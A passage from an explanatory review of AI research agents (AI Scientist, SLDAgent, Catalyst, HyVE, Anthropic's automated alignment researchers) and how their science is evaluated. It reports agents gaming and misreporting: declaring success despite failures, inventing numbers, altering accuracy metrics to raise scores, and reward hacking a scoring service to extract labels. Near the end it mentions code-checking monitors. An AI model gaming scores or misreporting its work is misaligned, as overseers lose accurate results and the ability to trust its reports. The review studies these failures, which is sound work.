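In their 2026 paper, Lu and colleagues report testing this version at a workshop of ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited work on ideas that had failed. The researchers gave the system this theme, filtered its outputs at every stage, and chose three papers to submit. They checked that each paper fitted the theme, its code correctly implemented the idea, and its formatting was right, but they didn't edit the papers. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones.

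One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6. The organisers said they would most likely have accepted it, but the researchers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three papers each have a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one will get in 97% of the time, and on average about two will. One acceptance out of three is therefore unremarkable, especially since people had picked the three papers. The researchers themselves judged that none of the papers met the main conference's standard.

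The successful paper was about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a network that has learned to evaluate short arithmetic expressions might fail on a longer one built from the same operations. The agent trained networks that read an expression one symbol at a time, and added a penalty to the loss:

total loss = prediction error + λ × average change in the internal state between symbols

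Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The hypothesis was that smoother internal states would help the network combine parts. Yamada and colleagues report that the penalty did not significantly improve results and sometimes made them worse.

The most likely reason is that the hypothesis was weak. In an expression like 3 + 5 × 2, neighbouring symbols have different roles, so a network may need its internal state to change sharply from one to the next. The workshop's reviewers complained that the paper gave too little reason to expect the penalty to help. Yamada and colleagues also found that the training and test data may have overlapped. If they did, the networks could have answered some test questions from memory, making the experiment a poor test of generalisation.

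### What the automated reviewer can measure

Lu and colleagues built an automated reviewer to grade many papers cheaply, and tested it by comparing its decisions with those of ICLR. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Random decisions score about 50%. The 2026 version of the reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024, which might have been in its language model's training data, and 66% on papers from 2025, which couldn't have been. Human reviewers scored 66% in an earlier NeurIPS experiment.

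However, the automated and human reviewers made opposite errors. On the 2025 papers, the automated reviewer accepted 83% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. Human reviewers accepted 48% and 17%, respectively. If a conference received 100 papers and accepted 32, the automated reviewer would, at those rates, accept about 27 of the 32 and 35 of the other 68. More than half of the papers it accepted would be ones the conference had rejected.

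A good score is therefore weak evidence that a single paper is good. Averages over many papers are more informative, and they rise steadily with newer language models. Some of the rise could come from better writing, because the reviewer reads the paper but doesn't rerun its experiments. Even if the reviewer agreed perfectly with human reviewers, its scores would be limited evidence of good science, because peer review is a weak test of research ability.

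### Tests by other researchers

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the first system on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They asked it for ideas that would save energy. It generated ten, and they supplied two more. Five of the twelve experiments (42%) failed because of coding errors. The failure rate was similar in the grokking run with Claude Sonnet 3.5, where 47% of the ideas that passed the novelty check failed at the experiments.

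The system judged all twelve ideas novel, including micro-batching, a well-known training technique. One of its experiments was supposed to compare four values of a setting but used the same value throughout. The system also didn't rerun the baseline, so it reported an improvement that the method, by design, can't produce. Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

Model fees came to $6 per paper, but each paper also took about 3.5 hours of human work, more than half of it spent writing the template. Beel and colleagues compared the results to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, though they considered the speed and price remarkable.

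They also gave the automated reviewer ten human papers, and it rejected nine, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted. The way it reaches a decision may explain why this seems to contradict its reported accuracy. In 2024, Lu and colleagues got their best results by counting every paper that scored at least 6 as accepted. When they used the reviewer's own accept-or-reject decision, it rejected 76% of the papers that human reviewers had accepted, close to the four out of five here.

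Beel and colleagues used one small dataset, one research area and GPT-4o, which wrote worse papers than Claude Sonnet 3.5 in the developers' tests. Their exact failure rates may not hold elsewhere. But errors such as the unchanged setting don't depend on the subject and can easily occur in a study of grokking.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, tried newer models with very little scaffolding. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan and Claude Code to run the experiments, and made four attempts at a complete research paper. Three failed. They identified six failure modes:

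- The agents fell back on defaults from their training data, such as outdated software libraries, even when instructions told them not to.
- They replaced a difficult method with a simpler one when they ran into trouble.
- They lost track of earlier decisions during long projects.
- They declared success despite obvious failures.
- They knew too little about the field.
- They showed weak scientific taste in designing experiments.

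The second failure is especially bad for science. In one project, an agent was supposed to combine a learned model of an environment with a tree-search planner. Training was slow, and after 1% of the steps the agent replaced the planner with a simpler, more familiar method. Any results would then have come from a different experiment than the one planned.

The fourth attempt studied a way to detect jailbreaks, prompts that get around a language model's safety training. The resulting paper got into Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. People helped choose the idea and edited the paper with Claude Code, partly to tone down overoptimistic claims.

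The jailbreak paper, like Sakana's workshop paper, reported a negative result. Such results can be valuable, but most new ideas fail, so an agent can produce one without having a good idea. Their value depends largely on whether anyone had good reason to expect the idea to work. The jailbreak paper seems stronger by this standard, because one reviewer called the detection method plausible and credited the paper with explaining why the method fails.

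### The Agentic Scientist

Sakana's latest system adds many more checks. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, October 2026) describes a process in which one agent must write down a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan and a list of criteria before a second agent runs anything. Several pairs of agents work in parallel and share their conclusions. Further agents then test the best program against baselines, run ablations, write the paper and check its claims against the results. The findings below are the developers' own.

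The result that comes closest to an explanation concerns Doc-to-LoRA, a method in which one network reads a document and produces a small change to a language model's weights. The model can then answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. The method processes long documents in chunks, and when it combines the weight changes from several chunks, the model confuses facts from different chunks. Over 40 rounds, the agents tried several kinds of fix. Redesigning the network or adding training objectives left accuracy at or below 51.7%. Making the combination depend on the question raised accuracy to 90.8%, and two smaller improvements raised it to 98.0%. The agents' paper concludes that the main difficulty is selecting the right chunk.

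This work is much better science than the compression paper, because the agents tested rival explanations by trying the fix that each one implied. However, they used an artificial task in which the model had to retrieve one four-digit number from a document containing up to four such facts. The problem also suited a search guided by a score, since whichever fix raised accuracy pointed to the cause. Grokking is harder to study this way, because many unrelated changes can make it happen sooner.

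Scores were also misleading in a separate test, where agents had to improve the training of a language model on mathematics problems. In two of the three runs with one combination of model and software, the agent changed how the system measured accuracy, for example by taking a majority vote over several answers. This raised the score without improving the training. The criteria hadn't ruled it out, and the researchers found it only by inspecting the programs by hand.

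Only one paper made with the system has gone through outside peer review. ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted it as a talk. The paper extends error diffusion, a way of training networks without backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients. People chose the topic, the benchmarks and the initial criteria, and checked the code and results. Before submission, they added text amounting to 17.5% of the draft and deleted 10.7%. Their changes included correcting a claim that the new method significantly outperformed the standard one, which it had only matched, and adding the missing reference to the original work on error diffusion.

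Lange and colleagues say that fully autonomous agents explore too narrow a range of ideas (a limited "ideation radius") and chase immediate improvements, so they can end up merely tuning hyperparameters. In the mathematics test, the gains came from combining published techniques, and Lange and colleagues don't count these gains as new discoveries.

Lange and colleagues also warn that a higher score often doesn't mean a better scientific contribution. Across 70 projects on five tasks, the correlation between task performance and the automated review score was 0.44, so one accounts for about 19% of the variance in the other. Neither score measures whether an idea is new. They expect precise specification and auditing to become central research skills as agents take over the coding. Their system can draft simple tasks from a short description but may fail on larger ones, and people prepared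 all five tasks in the comparison by hand.

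## Can agents discover laws of training and explain observed phenomena?

When people supply the data, agents can find formulas that predict large training runs about as well as published human formulas, and often better. They do much worse when they have to choose the experiments themselves. Given only a description of a puzzling training phenomenon, agents have also produced an explanation that their developer considers correct. But this was only one phenomenon, and the people who chose it already knew roughly what the answer was.

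### Why a scaling law has to extrapolate

A scaling law is useful mainly because it predicts training runs that nobody has paid for yet. A formula can fit every existing run and still fail at this. Suppose a model's loss depends on its number of weights, N, as follows:

loss = 1.7 + 400/N^0.34

The loss is 2.46 at N = 10^8, 2.05 at 10^9 and 1.86 at 10^10. An agent that has only the first two results might fit a pure power law, which has no floor. The curve passes exactly through both points, but it predicts 1.70 at 10^10 and 1.42 at 10^11. The true loss at 10^11 is 1.77, and the true floor is 1.7.

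More runs between N = 10^8 and 2 × 10^8 may not reveal the mistake. A pure power law that matches the true loss at both ends is off by at most about 0.003 in between, and variation between seeds could easily hide an error that small. A single run at N = 10^7 would take less compute than any of these and make the error much easier to detect. The power law through the original two points predicts a loss of 2.96 there, but the true loss is 3.37.

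### A search for formulas

*Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find scaling laws, using more than 5,000 training experiments collected from the literature. Its abstract mentions seven tasks, but the benchmark, SLDBench, has eight according to *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with one author in common. In each task, the agent gets the results of smaller runs and must write a formula that predicts the results of larger ones. The constants may differ between groups of runs, such as model families, but the form of the formula must stay the same.

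The score is R², which compares the formula's errors with the spread of the test results:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean test result)

A perfect formula scores 1. Always guessing the mean of the test results scores 0, though nobody could know that mean in advance. Bad formulas can score far below 0. In the example above, the pure power law fits both known points perfectly but scores about −39 on the runs at 10^10 and 10^11. The score is so low because the true loss barely changes between those two sizes.

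Lin and colleagues also built an agent for the job, SLDAgent. The details and scores that follow come from a third-party summary, Paper Notes' *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?*. Each candidate in SLDAgent's search consists of one program that contains the formula and another that fits the formula's constants to the data. The search starts from a power law and a standard fitting method. At each step, a language model changes the formula, the fitting method or both in an earlier candidate. The system then runs the new candidate, scores its fit to the supplied data, and saves it with its score. It usually builds on high-scoring candidates, but it also keeps five separate populations and preserves some unusual candidates so that the search doesn't settle too early on one kind of formula. The search doesn't use the large test runs.

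Changing both programs together makes sense because a good formula looks bad if the fitting method finds the wrong constants. Paper Notes gives these average R² scores over five runs, with every agent using GPT-5:

| Task | Human formula | Codex | Goose | SLDAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel scaling | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Vocabulary size | 0.966 | 0.977 | 0.962 | 0.987 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.957 | 0.855 | 0.899 | 0.993 |
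| Mixture of data sources | 0.671 | 0.933 | 0.944 | 0.988 |
| Mixture of experts | 0.703 | 0.649 | 0.813 | 0.773 |
| Limited data | 0.911 | 0.763 | 0.894 | 0.944 |
| Learning rate and batch size | −0.076 | −0.039 | 0.280 | 0.604 |
| U-shaped curves | −1.000 | −0.740 | −0.232 | −0.305 |
| Average | 0.517 | 0.550 | 0.695 | 0.748 |

SLDAgent beat the human formulas on seven of the eight tasks and matched them on the other. But about three quarters of its lead in average score comes from two tasks where the human formulas failed. On one of these, U-shaped curves, SLDAgent also failed, though less badly. On the other six tasks, the human formulas average 0.87 and SLDAgent's average 0.95. Goose, a general-purpose agent, also beat the human average and did better than SLDAgent on two tasks, so a specialised search isn't always necessary.

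### What the discovered formulas add

The fine-tuning task concerns further training of a finished model, with D as the amount of new data. The human formula is

L = θ2 + θ0 / (D^θ1 + θ3)

and SLDAgent's is

L = θ2 + θ0 / (1 + (D/θ3)^θ1)

For positive θ3, the human formula and SLDAgent's describe exactly the same curves. Dividing the top and bottom of the human formula's fraction by θ3 gives SLDAgent's formula, with different values for the constants. SLDAgent's higher score, 0.993 against 0.957, therefore probably comes from better-fitted constants. Paper Notes presents SLDAgent's formula as more principled because its θ3 is an amount of data and marks where the curve bends, and that is an advantage.

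SLDAgent's formula is easier to fit because changing θ1 doesn't move the point where the curve bends. Suppose the curve bends at a million examples. In the human formula, θ3 must be 1,000 if θ1 is 0.5 but about 16,000 if θ1 is 0.7, so the fitting method has to change both constants together. In SLDAgent's formula, θ3 is a million in both cases. The change is useful, but we learn nothing new about fine-tuning from it.

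The formula for mixture-of-experts models is more original. These models contain several subnetworks, called experts, and use only some of them for each input. With N weights and E experts, SLDAgent found

L = θ1·N^θ2 / (1 + θ3·E^θ4) + θ5·N^(0.6·θ2) + θ6

If θ2 is negative and θ4 is positive, the loss approaches the floor θ6 as N and E grow. The human formula doesn't guarantee this and can give absurd predictions for very large models. Paper Notes reports an R² of 0.891 for this formula and 0.732 for the human one. However, the second exponent is 0.6 times the first, and unless somebody can derive that number, it may be an accident of the data.

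A formula can be useful without an explanation of why it works. According to Paper Notes, researchers used a discovered formula to choose the learning rate and batch size for a model with a billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. The model reached a loss of 2.0776, compared with 2.0762 for the best known settings. Loss often changes little near the best settings, though, so a less accurate formula might also have come close.

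### When the agent chooses the experiments

SLDBench gives agents all the data, which removes one of the hardest parts of finding a scaling law. Meng and colleagues therefore also tested agents in a setting where they choose which experimental results to see. An agent sees a list of experiments and how much each would add to its resource use, usually measured in training compute. It can request results in as many rounds as it likes. No training takes place, because the experiments have already been run and their results recorded.

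Meng and colleagues collected 127 scenarios and kept 30 on which a simple power law did poorly. Eight agent systems attempted each task three times with the results supplied and three times when they had to buy them. The last column gives the median cost of an agent's purchases as a share of the whole list's cost.

| Model | Median R², results supplied | Median R², agent buys | Median share of cost |
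|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.751 | 0.570 | 4.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.742 | 0.555 | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.728 | 0.540 | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.728 | 0.514 | 35.2% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.746 | 0.398 | 5.4% |
| Hy4-Preview | 0.737 | 0.350 | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.753 | 0.255 | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.723 | 0.235 | 17.6% |

When the systems were given the results, they scored almost equally, and all of them clearly beat the simple power law's median of 0.455. When they had to buy the results, every system did worse and their scores differed widely. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from first place to seventh. The share of runs that scored zero or less, or produced no valid score, rose from 11.4% to 31.7%.

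Part of this decline occurred because agents limited their spending. The instructions set no budget and said only that the researchers would report spending alongside accuracy. Spending did not affect the score, so buying every result would have been a safe strategy. Only 67 of the 720 runs did so, and they scored about as well as runs that were given the results. In real research, however, buying every result is seldom possible, so it still matters how well agents choose.

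Those choices leaned heavily towards low-compute experiments. Meng and colleagues tested the effect of this by fitting their simple power law to data selected by fixed rules. With 2% of the full budget, taking the experiments that used the least compute from every group gave a median R² of −1.456. Taking experiments with a range of compute from each group raised it to −0.005. This is the same problem as in the opening example, where many runs of similar size weren't enough to find the floor.

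One task was to predict the errors of image models in 22 groups, each with its own architecture and training objective. DeepSeek V4 Pro obtained eight results in each of four groups that needed little compute and used them to work out the shape of the curve. For 14 other groups, it obtained results from only two small runs each and assumed the same exponent applied. Its formula scored −10.8, and those 14 groups accounted for 96% of the squared error. The agent could have tested the assumption with a few larger runs in some of those groups.

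Spending more did not guarantee a better score. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash spent nearly the same share of the budget, but their median scores were 0.555 and 0.235. Claude Opus 5.5 did best and spent only 4% of the budget. Small differences in the ranking mean little, because each system had only three attempts per task and often succeeded on one and failed on the next.

The test also didn't require agents to decide which variables to study or over what ranges, because they could choose only from experiments that researchers had already thought worth running. Even an agent that succeeds has found only a regularity, which still needs explaining.

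### Imbue's clustering neurons

Imbue's *Autonomous theory discovery* (2026) describes a direct attempt to automate explanation. Imbue is an AI company, and Simon, first author on the learning-mechanics paper, is affiliated with it. *Automating AI model research with evolution* (2026), also from Imbue, describes how Catalyst, Imbue's open-source research tool, can also improve the training of nanochat, a small language model. The results below are Imbue's own.

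The phenomenon occurs in a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and 500 hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by two weights and adds the results. It outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Because a neuron has two input weights, a plot can show it as a point on a plane. The network has to learn this function:

x1 + x2 + |x1| + |x2|

Since x + |x| equals 2x when x is positive and zero otherwise, two kinds of neuron are enough, one that responds to x1 and one that responds to x2. All the weights start extremely close to zero. During training, the neurons first line up along the diagonal, where they respond equally to both inputs, and then split into two directions. Researchers call this split a bifurcation.

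The split isn't very surprising, since the function needs two kinds of neuron. It also makes sense that some neurons leave the diagonal earlier than others, because they start with different random weights. But the people at Imbue weren't sure why the neurons leave in distinct clusters instead of one by one.

Catalyst's agents found in experiments that the clustering depended on the starting scale of the weights, the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of training examples used in each update of the weights. Imbue originally used a batch size of 10. With larger batches, the clusters mostly disappeared and most neurons moved independently.

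That result means the function to be learned and the random starting weights can't produce the clusters by themselves, because they are the same at every batch size. A good explanation has to include how small batches affect the neurons. People at Imbue used this clue to sketch an explanation, and Catalyst helped them complete it and tried to falsify it.

### Competing theories

Imbue then tested whether Catalyst could find the explanation from a description of the phenomenon, without the human sketch. None of the language models produced a complete explanation in a single attempt. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes started in the right direction, while Claude Opus 4.8 almost never identified the connection with batches on its first try.

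Catalyst therefore develops several theories at once and makes them compete:

1. **Starting ideas.** One agent explores the phenomenon and selects several distinct ideas. Separate agents turn each idea into a theory, supported by mathematics, experiments or both.
2. **Falsification reviews.** Reviewers that work independently of the writers try to falsify every statement in a theory. They also look for things it fails to explain.
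3. **Blind predictions.** The system picks up to ten relevant experiments that earlier agents have run. For each theory, an agent sees the set-ups without the results and predicts what happened. It can decline if the theory doesn't apply. Another agent then compares the predictions with the results and ranks the theories.
4. **Fitness scores.** Each theory receives a combined score for accurate predictions, the share of experiments it covers, sound reasoning, completeness, brevity and adherence to the user's instructions.
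5. **Improvement.** The system picks theories to work on, favouring those with high scores. Most often an agent repairs the flaws that reviewers found. Sometimes it shortens the theory or writes a fundamentally different one. The results go back to the reviewers.

The fifth step makes the system less likely to spend all its effort on the first plausible idea. For the same reason, different lines of theories don't share experimental results, although this means agents repeat some experiments.

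The agent making a prediction can't see the result, but the prediction isn't fully blind if the experiment came from the work that produced the theory, because the theory was already shaped to fit it. Comparing rival theories on a shared pool of experiments helps, because each theory is also tested on experiments that came from work on the others. Experiments run after all the theories are final would be a better test. The accuracy score only ranks the theories against each other, so the best theory in a bad group can still score well.

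Imbue reports that after five rounds, the runs with Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had all converged on the right explanation, but a run with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 had not. Opus almost never found the connection with batches in a single attempt, so its success suggests that the loop itself helped, though the loop also gave it many more attempts and a lot more computation.

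Imbue published the highest-scoring theory from the Sonnet run and considers its mechanism correct but its presentation rough, with some remaining errors and gaps. People at Imbue also judged which theories pointed in the right direction, regardless of the details. They could do this because they already had an explanation to compare the theories with. A known explanation helps when testing a tool, but the experiment therefore doesn't show how well Catalyst would do on a question that nobody can answer yet, or whether anyone could recognise the right theory.

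The choice of problem also helped, because the phenomenon was clearly visible, the network was tiny, and changing one setting made the clusters vanish. Imbue says that broad questions are still unlikely to give useful results and that users need to know which direction to pursue. It warns that Catalyst can invent results or present known findings as its own, and strongly advises against submitting Catalyst's output for publication.

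Imbue's most important reservation may be that current agents struggle to create new frameworks or abstractions. Explaining the clusters apparently didn't require any, but explaining other phenomena might. To explain grokking, Varma and colleagues introduced the idea of a circuit's efficiency, and most of their predictions followed from it. An agent that can only combine existing concepts could solve many small puzzles and still miss an explanation like that.

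Agents can also help with such work without supplying the explanation. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (2026), a study of grokking, reports that Claude wrote the code, ran the preregistered experiments (planned and recorded in advance), and helped draft the text, all under the author's direction.

### Prediction without explanation

Catalyst doesn't simply choose the theory that makes the best predictions because, as Imbue points out, the training program, together with the data and random seeds, already predicts any phenomenon in a neural network perfectly. Running it reproduces the observed result but doesn't explain why it happened.

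Imbue says this "theory" doesn't transfer to other settings. That is slightly too strong, because a researcher can change the batch size in the program, rerun it and get the right answer for the new setting. But each answer requires running the experiment. The researcher can't tell from the program which of its settings matter, or whether to expect the same clusters in a different network. To find out, they would have to try many settings and work out the pattern themselves.

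A scaling law does better because its few constants replace thousands of runs and can be used to make predictions without any training. But it can still leave the main question open. For example, SLDAgent's mixture-of-experts formula contains an unexplained 0.6.

Catalyst's other scores are meant to measure what accuracy leaves out. The length score would count against a theory that just copied the program, and the coverage score counts against one that makes a few safe predictions and declines the rest. These measures are sensible, but a theory could be short, accurate and broad without explaining why its predictions are true. Imbue admits that its scoring is incomplete and doubts that there is a single answer to what makes a theory good. It mentions a suggestion from mathematics that theorems are important when they make many further discoveries possible. The same is probably true of explanations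 in deep learning, but when an agent proposes one, nobody can yet measure how many discoveries it will make possible.

A good explanation should also lead people to experiments they would not otherwise have tried, as happened with ungrokking. Imbue could test its theory of the clusters this way, for instance by using it to predict an unfamiliar effect in another network and checking whether the effect occurs.

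### Explaining the inside of trained networks

Agents have done more work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls it a "dream problem" for research agents, partly because agents can test a claim about a network component by removing or changing that component.

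The clearest tests use networks whose mechanisms people already know. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested an agent called HyVE on 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. One transformer calculates what fraction of the symbols so far are the letter x. One of its components marks each x, and another averages the marks. HyVE is told which components matter and has to find out what they do. It observes a component, proposes a role for it, and tests that hypothesis by intervening on the component. If the test fails, it tries another hypothesis.

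| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen 3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct general role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Whole task identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because there are only five general roles and always guessing the most common one would be right 44% of the time. Describing what a component does, rather than naming its general role, was much harder. The stronger models' initial hypotheses usually fitted the observations, and more of their failures came later, from incomplete tests, code errors or hypotheses that the agent never confirmed or ruled out. Better coding should remove some of these failures, but designing a test that can expose a wrong hypothesis takes research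 judgement.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, HyVE also correctly explained eight of ten components in the part of a real language model, Llama-3-8B, that adds three numbers. But other researchers had already published an analysis of this mechanism, so some of the answer could have come from Claude's training data.

Agents' memory of published results is a serious problem in such tests. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, compared explanations from an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 with expert explanations from six published analyses. One of these analyses explains how a language model completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Claude could list the components involved and their roles without any experimental data. When working as the agent, it didn't mention that it recognised the task.

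To test whether the agent used its experimental results, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with scrambled ones. Performance fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so the agent wasn't relying on memory alone. Below that level, performance barely changed, either because the agent remembered the answer or because it could still find the pattern despite the noise.

Letting the agent design its own experiments didn't reliably improve its answers. A model given a fixed set of results and one attempt at an explanation did about as well. In contrast, *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports that agents improved on one-off explanations by testing competing hypotheses about individual internal features. Both results may be right, since a model can often guess a component's role in the published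 circuits from the task, but may have fewer clues about an unfamiliar feature.

The expert answers were not always right either. Experts had described one component of the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues tested the component on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that disagreed with the experts here would lose marks even though its description might be better.

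The *Mechanist* system of Wang and colleagues went beyond published mechanisms to study how language models deal with false beliefs. Suppose a prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. A model should answer "New Jersey" when asked where the final is and "Los Angeles" when asked where James thinks it is, but models sometimes confuse the two.

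In Pythia-1B, the agents found that the two kinds of question relied on separate attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Disabling one head reduced accuracy on questions about James's belief from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on factual questions was still 0.71. Disabling three other heads reduced factual accuracy from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy about James's belief to 1.00. The model's general ability to predict text hardly changed in either case. This is good evidence that the heads have different functions, because a loss of general ability would have reduced accuracy on both kinds of question.

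The agents then examined saved copies of the model from different stages of training. The ability to report another person's belief appeared within about 2,000 steps, while the ability to keep the facts separate developed gradually over the rest of training. In both cases, disabling the relevant heads did more damage as the ability grew. Strengthening the right heads also improved accuracy, by 15.3 points in a 410-million-weight model, 8.8 points in Pythia-1B and 3.5 points in a 2.8-billion-weight model. Because the gain shrank as the models got larger, the method may not help much in today's largest models.

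Wang and colleagues call the result a "mechanism theory of belief". It identifies the heads and shows when they become important, which is more than a correlation. But it doesn't explain why training creates separate heads for the two functions, or why one ability appears so much earlier than the other. A theory of training would need to explain both, and preferably predict how different training data would change the order in which the abilities appear.

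## How well do agents do when progress is measured by a score?

Research agents do best on scored tasks, which are research tasks whose results are graded automatically. In two studies by Anthropic, Claude's developer, teams of Claude agents scored higher than human researchers on problems in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Conditions favoured the agents in both studies, and one of their better methods made no clear difference in Anthropic's production training. Other studies find that high-scoring agents mostly recombine known techniques.

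### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People can still judge many of a model's answers correctly, but if models become much more capable than people, developers will have to train them on human judgements that are often wrong. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem. A small language model, the weak teacher, labels the training data and makes many mistakes. Researchers then train a larger model, the strong student, on only those labels and try to make it perform as well as it would with correct ones.

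Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "ceiling" is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels, and "result" is the student's accuracy under the method being tested. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means the student is right 64.6% of the time, and a PGR of 0.97 means 79.4%.

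The teacher had half a billion weights and the student four billion. Their main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Each training run took less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas. They worked in separate computing environments but shared findings and code. None of the agents had the correct labels. To test a method, an agent sent its predictions to a scoring service, which returned the PGR. There was no limit on how often an agent could do this.

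Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four known methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

### How fair the comparison is

Both sides used the same models, data and score, but the two researchers only tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also worked about seven times as long, assuming the researchers worked eight-hour days and so spent 112 hours between them. The costs were probably closer than the hours. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in its later study, 112 hours would cost $16,800, plus GPU time.

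Being able to score as many attempts as they liked probably helped the agents too. Researchers normally choose between methods on validation data and use the test data once, at the end. The agents could check the test score after every attempt and keep whatever scored best, including lucky results. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set. But luck is very unlikely to explain the whole difference between 0.23 and 0.97, and the best method also worked on two other kinds of data. A fairer test would give people the same budget, let them invent methods, and compare both sides on data that neither had used.

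Even if the agents won fairly, they depended on PGR, which nobody can calculate without the correct labels. Nobody would have those labels for a model more capable than its supervisors, so developers would have to rely on methods found on easier tasks.

### What helped the agents

Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents. In one team, each agent started with a different, deliberately vague research direction. The other team got no directions. The team with directions improved much faster and finished with a higher PGR, though with only one team in each condition, some of the difference could be luck.

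The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. To track this, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculated the entropy of the result:

H = −Σ p_i × log₂(p_i)

Here p_i is the share of agents working on family i. If nine agents work on nine different families, H is about 3.2 bits. If six use self-training and the other three each try something different, H is about 1.4 bits. If all nine use self-training, H is 0. Entropy fell quickly in the undirected team, but giving agents different starting directions largely prevented this.

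During development, the researchers also tried making the agents follow a fixed workflow, from proposing ideas through planning, coding and training to analysis. This did worse than no workflow. Agents that could choose their own next step often ran a small experiment to test the assumption behind an idea before starting full training. Under the fixed workflow, ideas went to full training without this test. Having Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance also worked badly. The ideas clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded principled failed in practice.

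A search that selected ideas by PGR alone had a different weakness, because it could abandon a good idea that scored badly for a fixable reason. For example, the learning rate might be too high, making training unstable. An agent that reads the training logs can notice this, lower the learning rate and try again. All of these lessons come from development logs, and Wen and colleagues did not validate them at full scale.

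### Where the methods stopped working

Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had found on the chat data and applied them to checking code and mathematics answers, allowing only the hyperparameters to change. The best method worked on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

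Wen and colleagues also tried one of the better methods in Anthropic's production training system, with Claude Sonnet 4. The method uses the teacher's confidence and the untrained student's own preference to estimate how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right, then trains the student on the corrected labels. It had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, but in production it gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The untrained student's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences in too simple a way, so a better implementation might still work.

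### Reward hacking

Some agents engaged in reward hacking, raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. They found accidental patterns in the data that correlated with the right answers. They tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest model. They also used the scoring service to learn some of the correct labels, and on the coding task they found the answers without using the teacher or the student.

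None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours. Test data from a different source didn't expose every hack, because some of the accidental patterns in the mathematics and coding data held there too. Wen and colleagues therefore used the chat data, which was harder to hack, for the main experiment, and they recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

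### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), had stricter rules. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were asked to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief).

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. Agents were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the test questions. Before a run, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method. Two separate Claude monitors then checked the code, one against the rules and the other against the paper.

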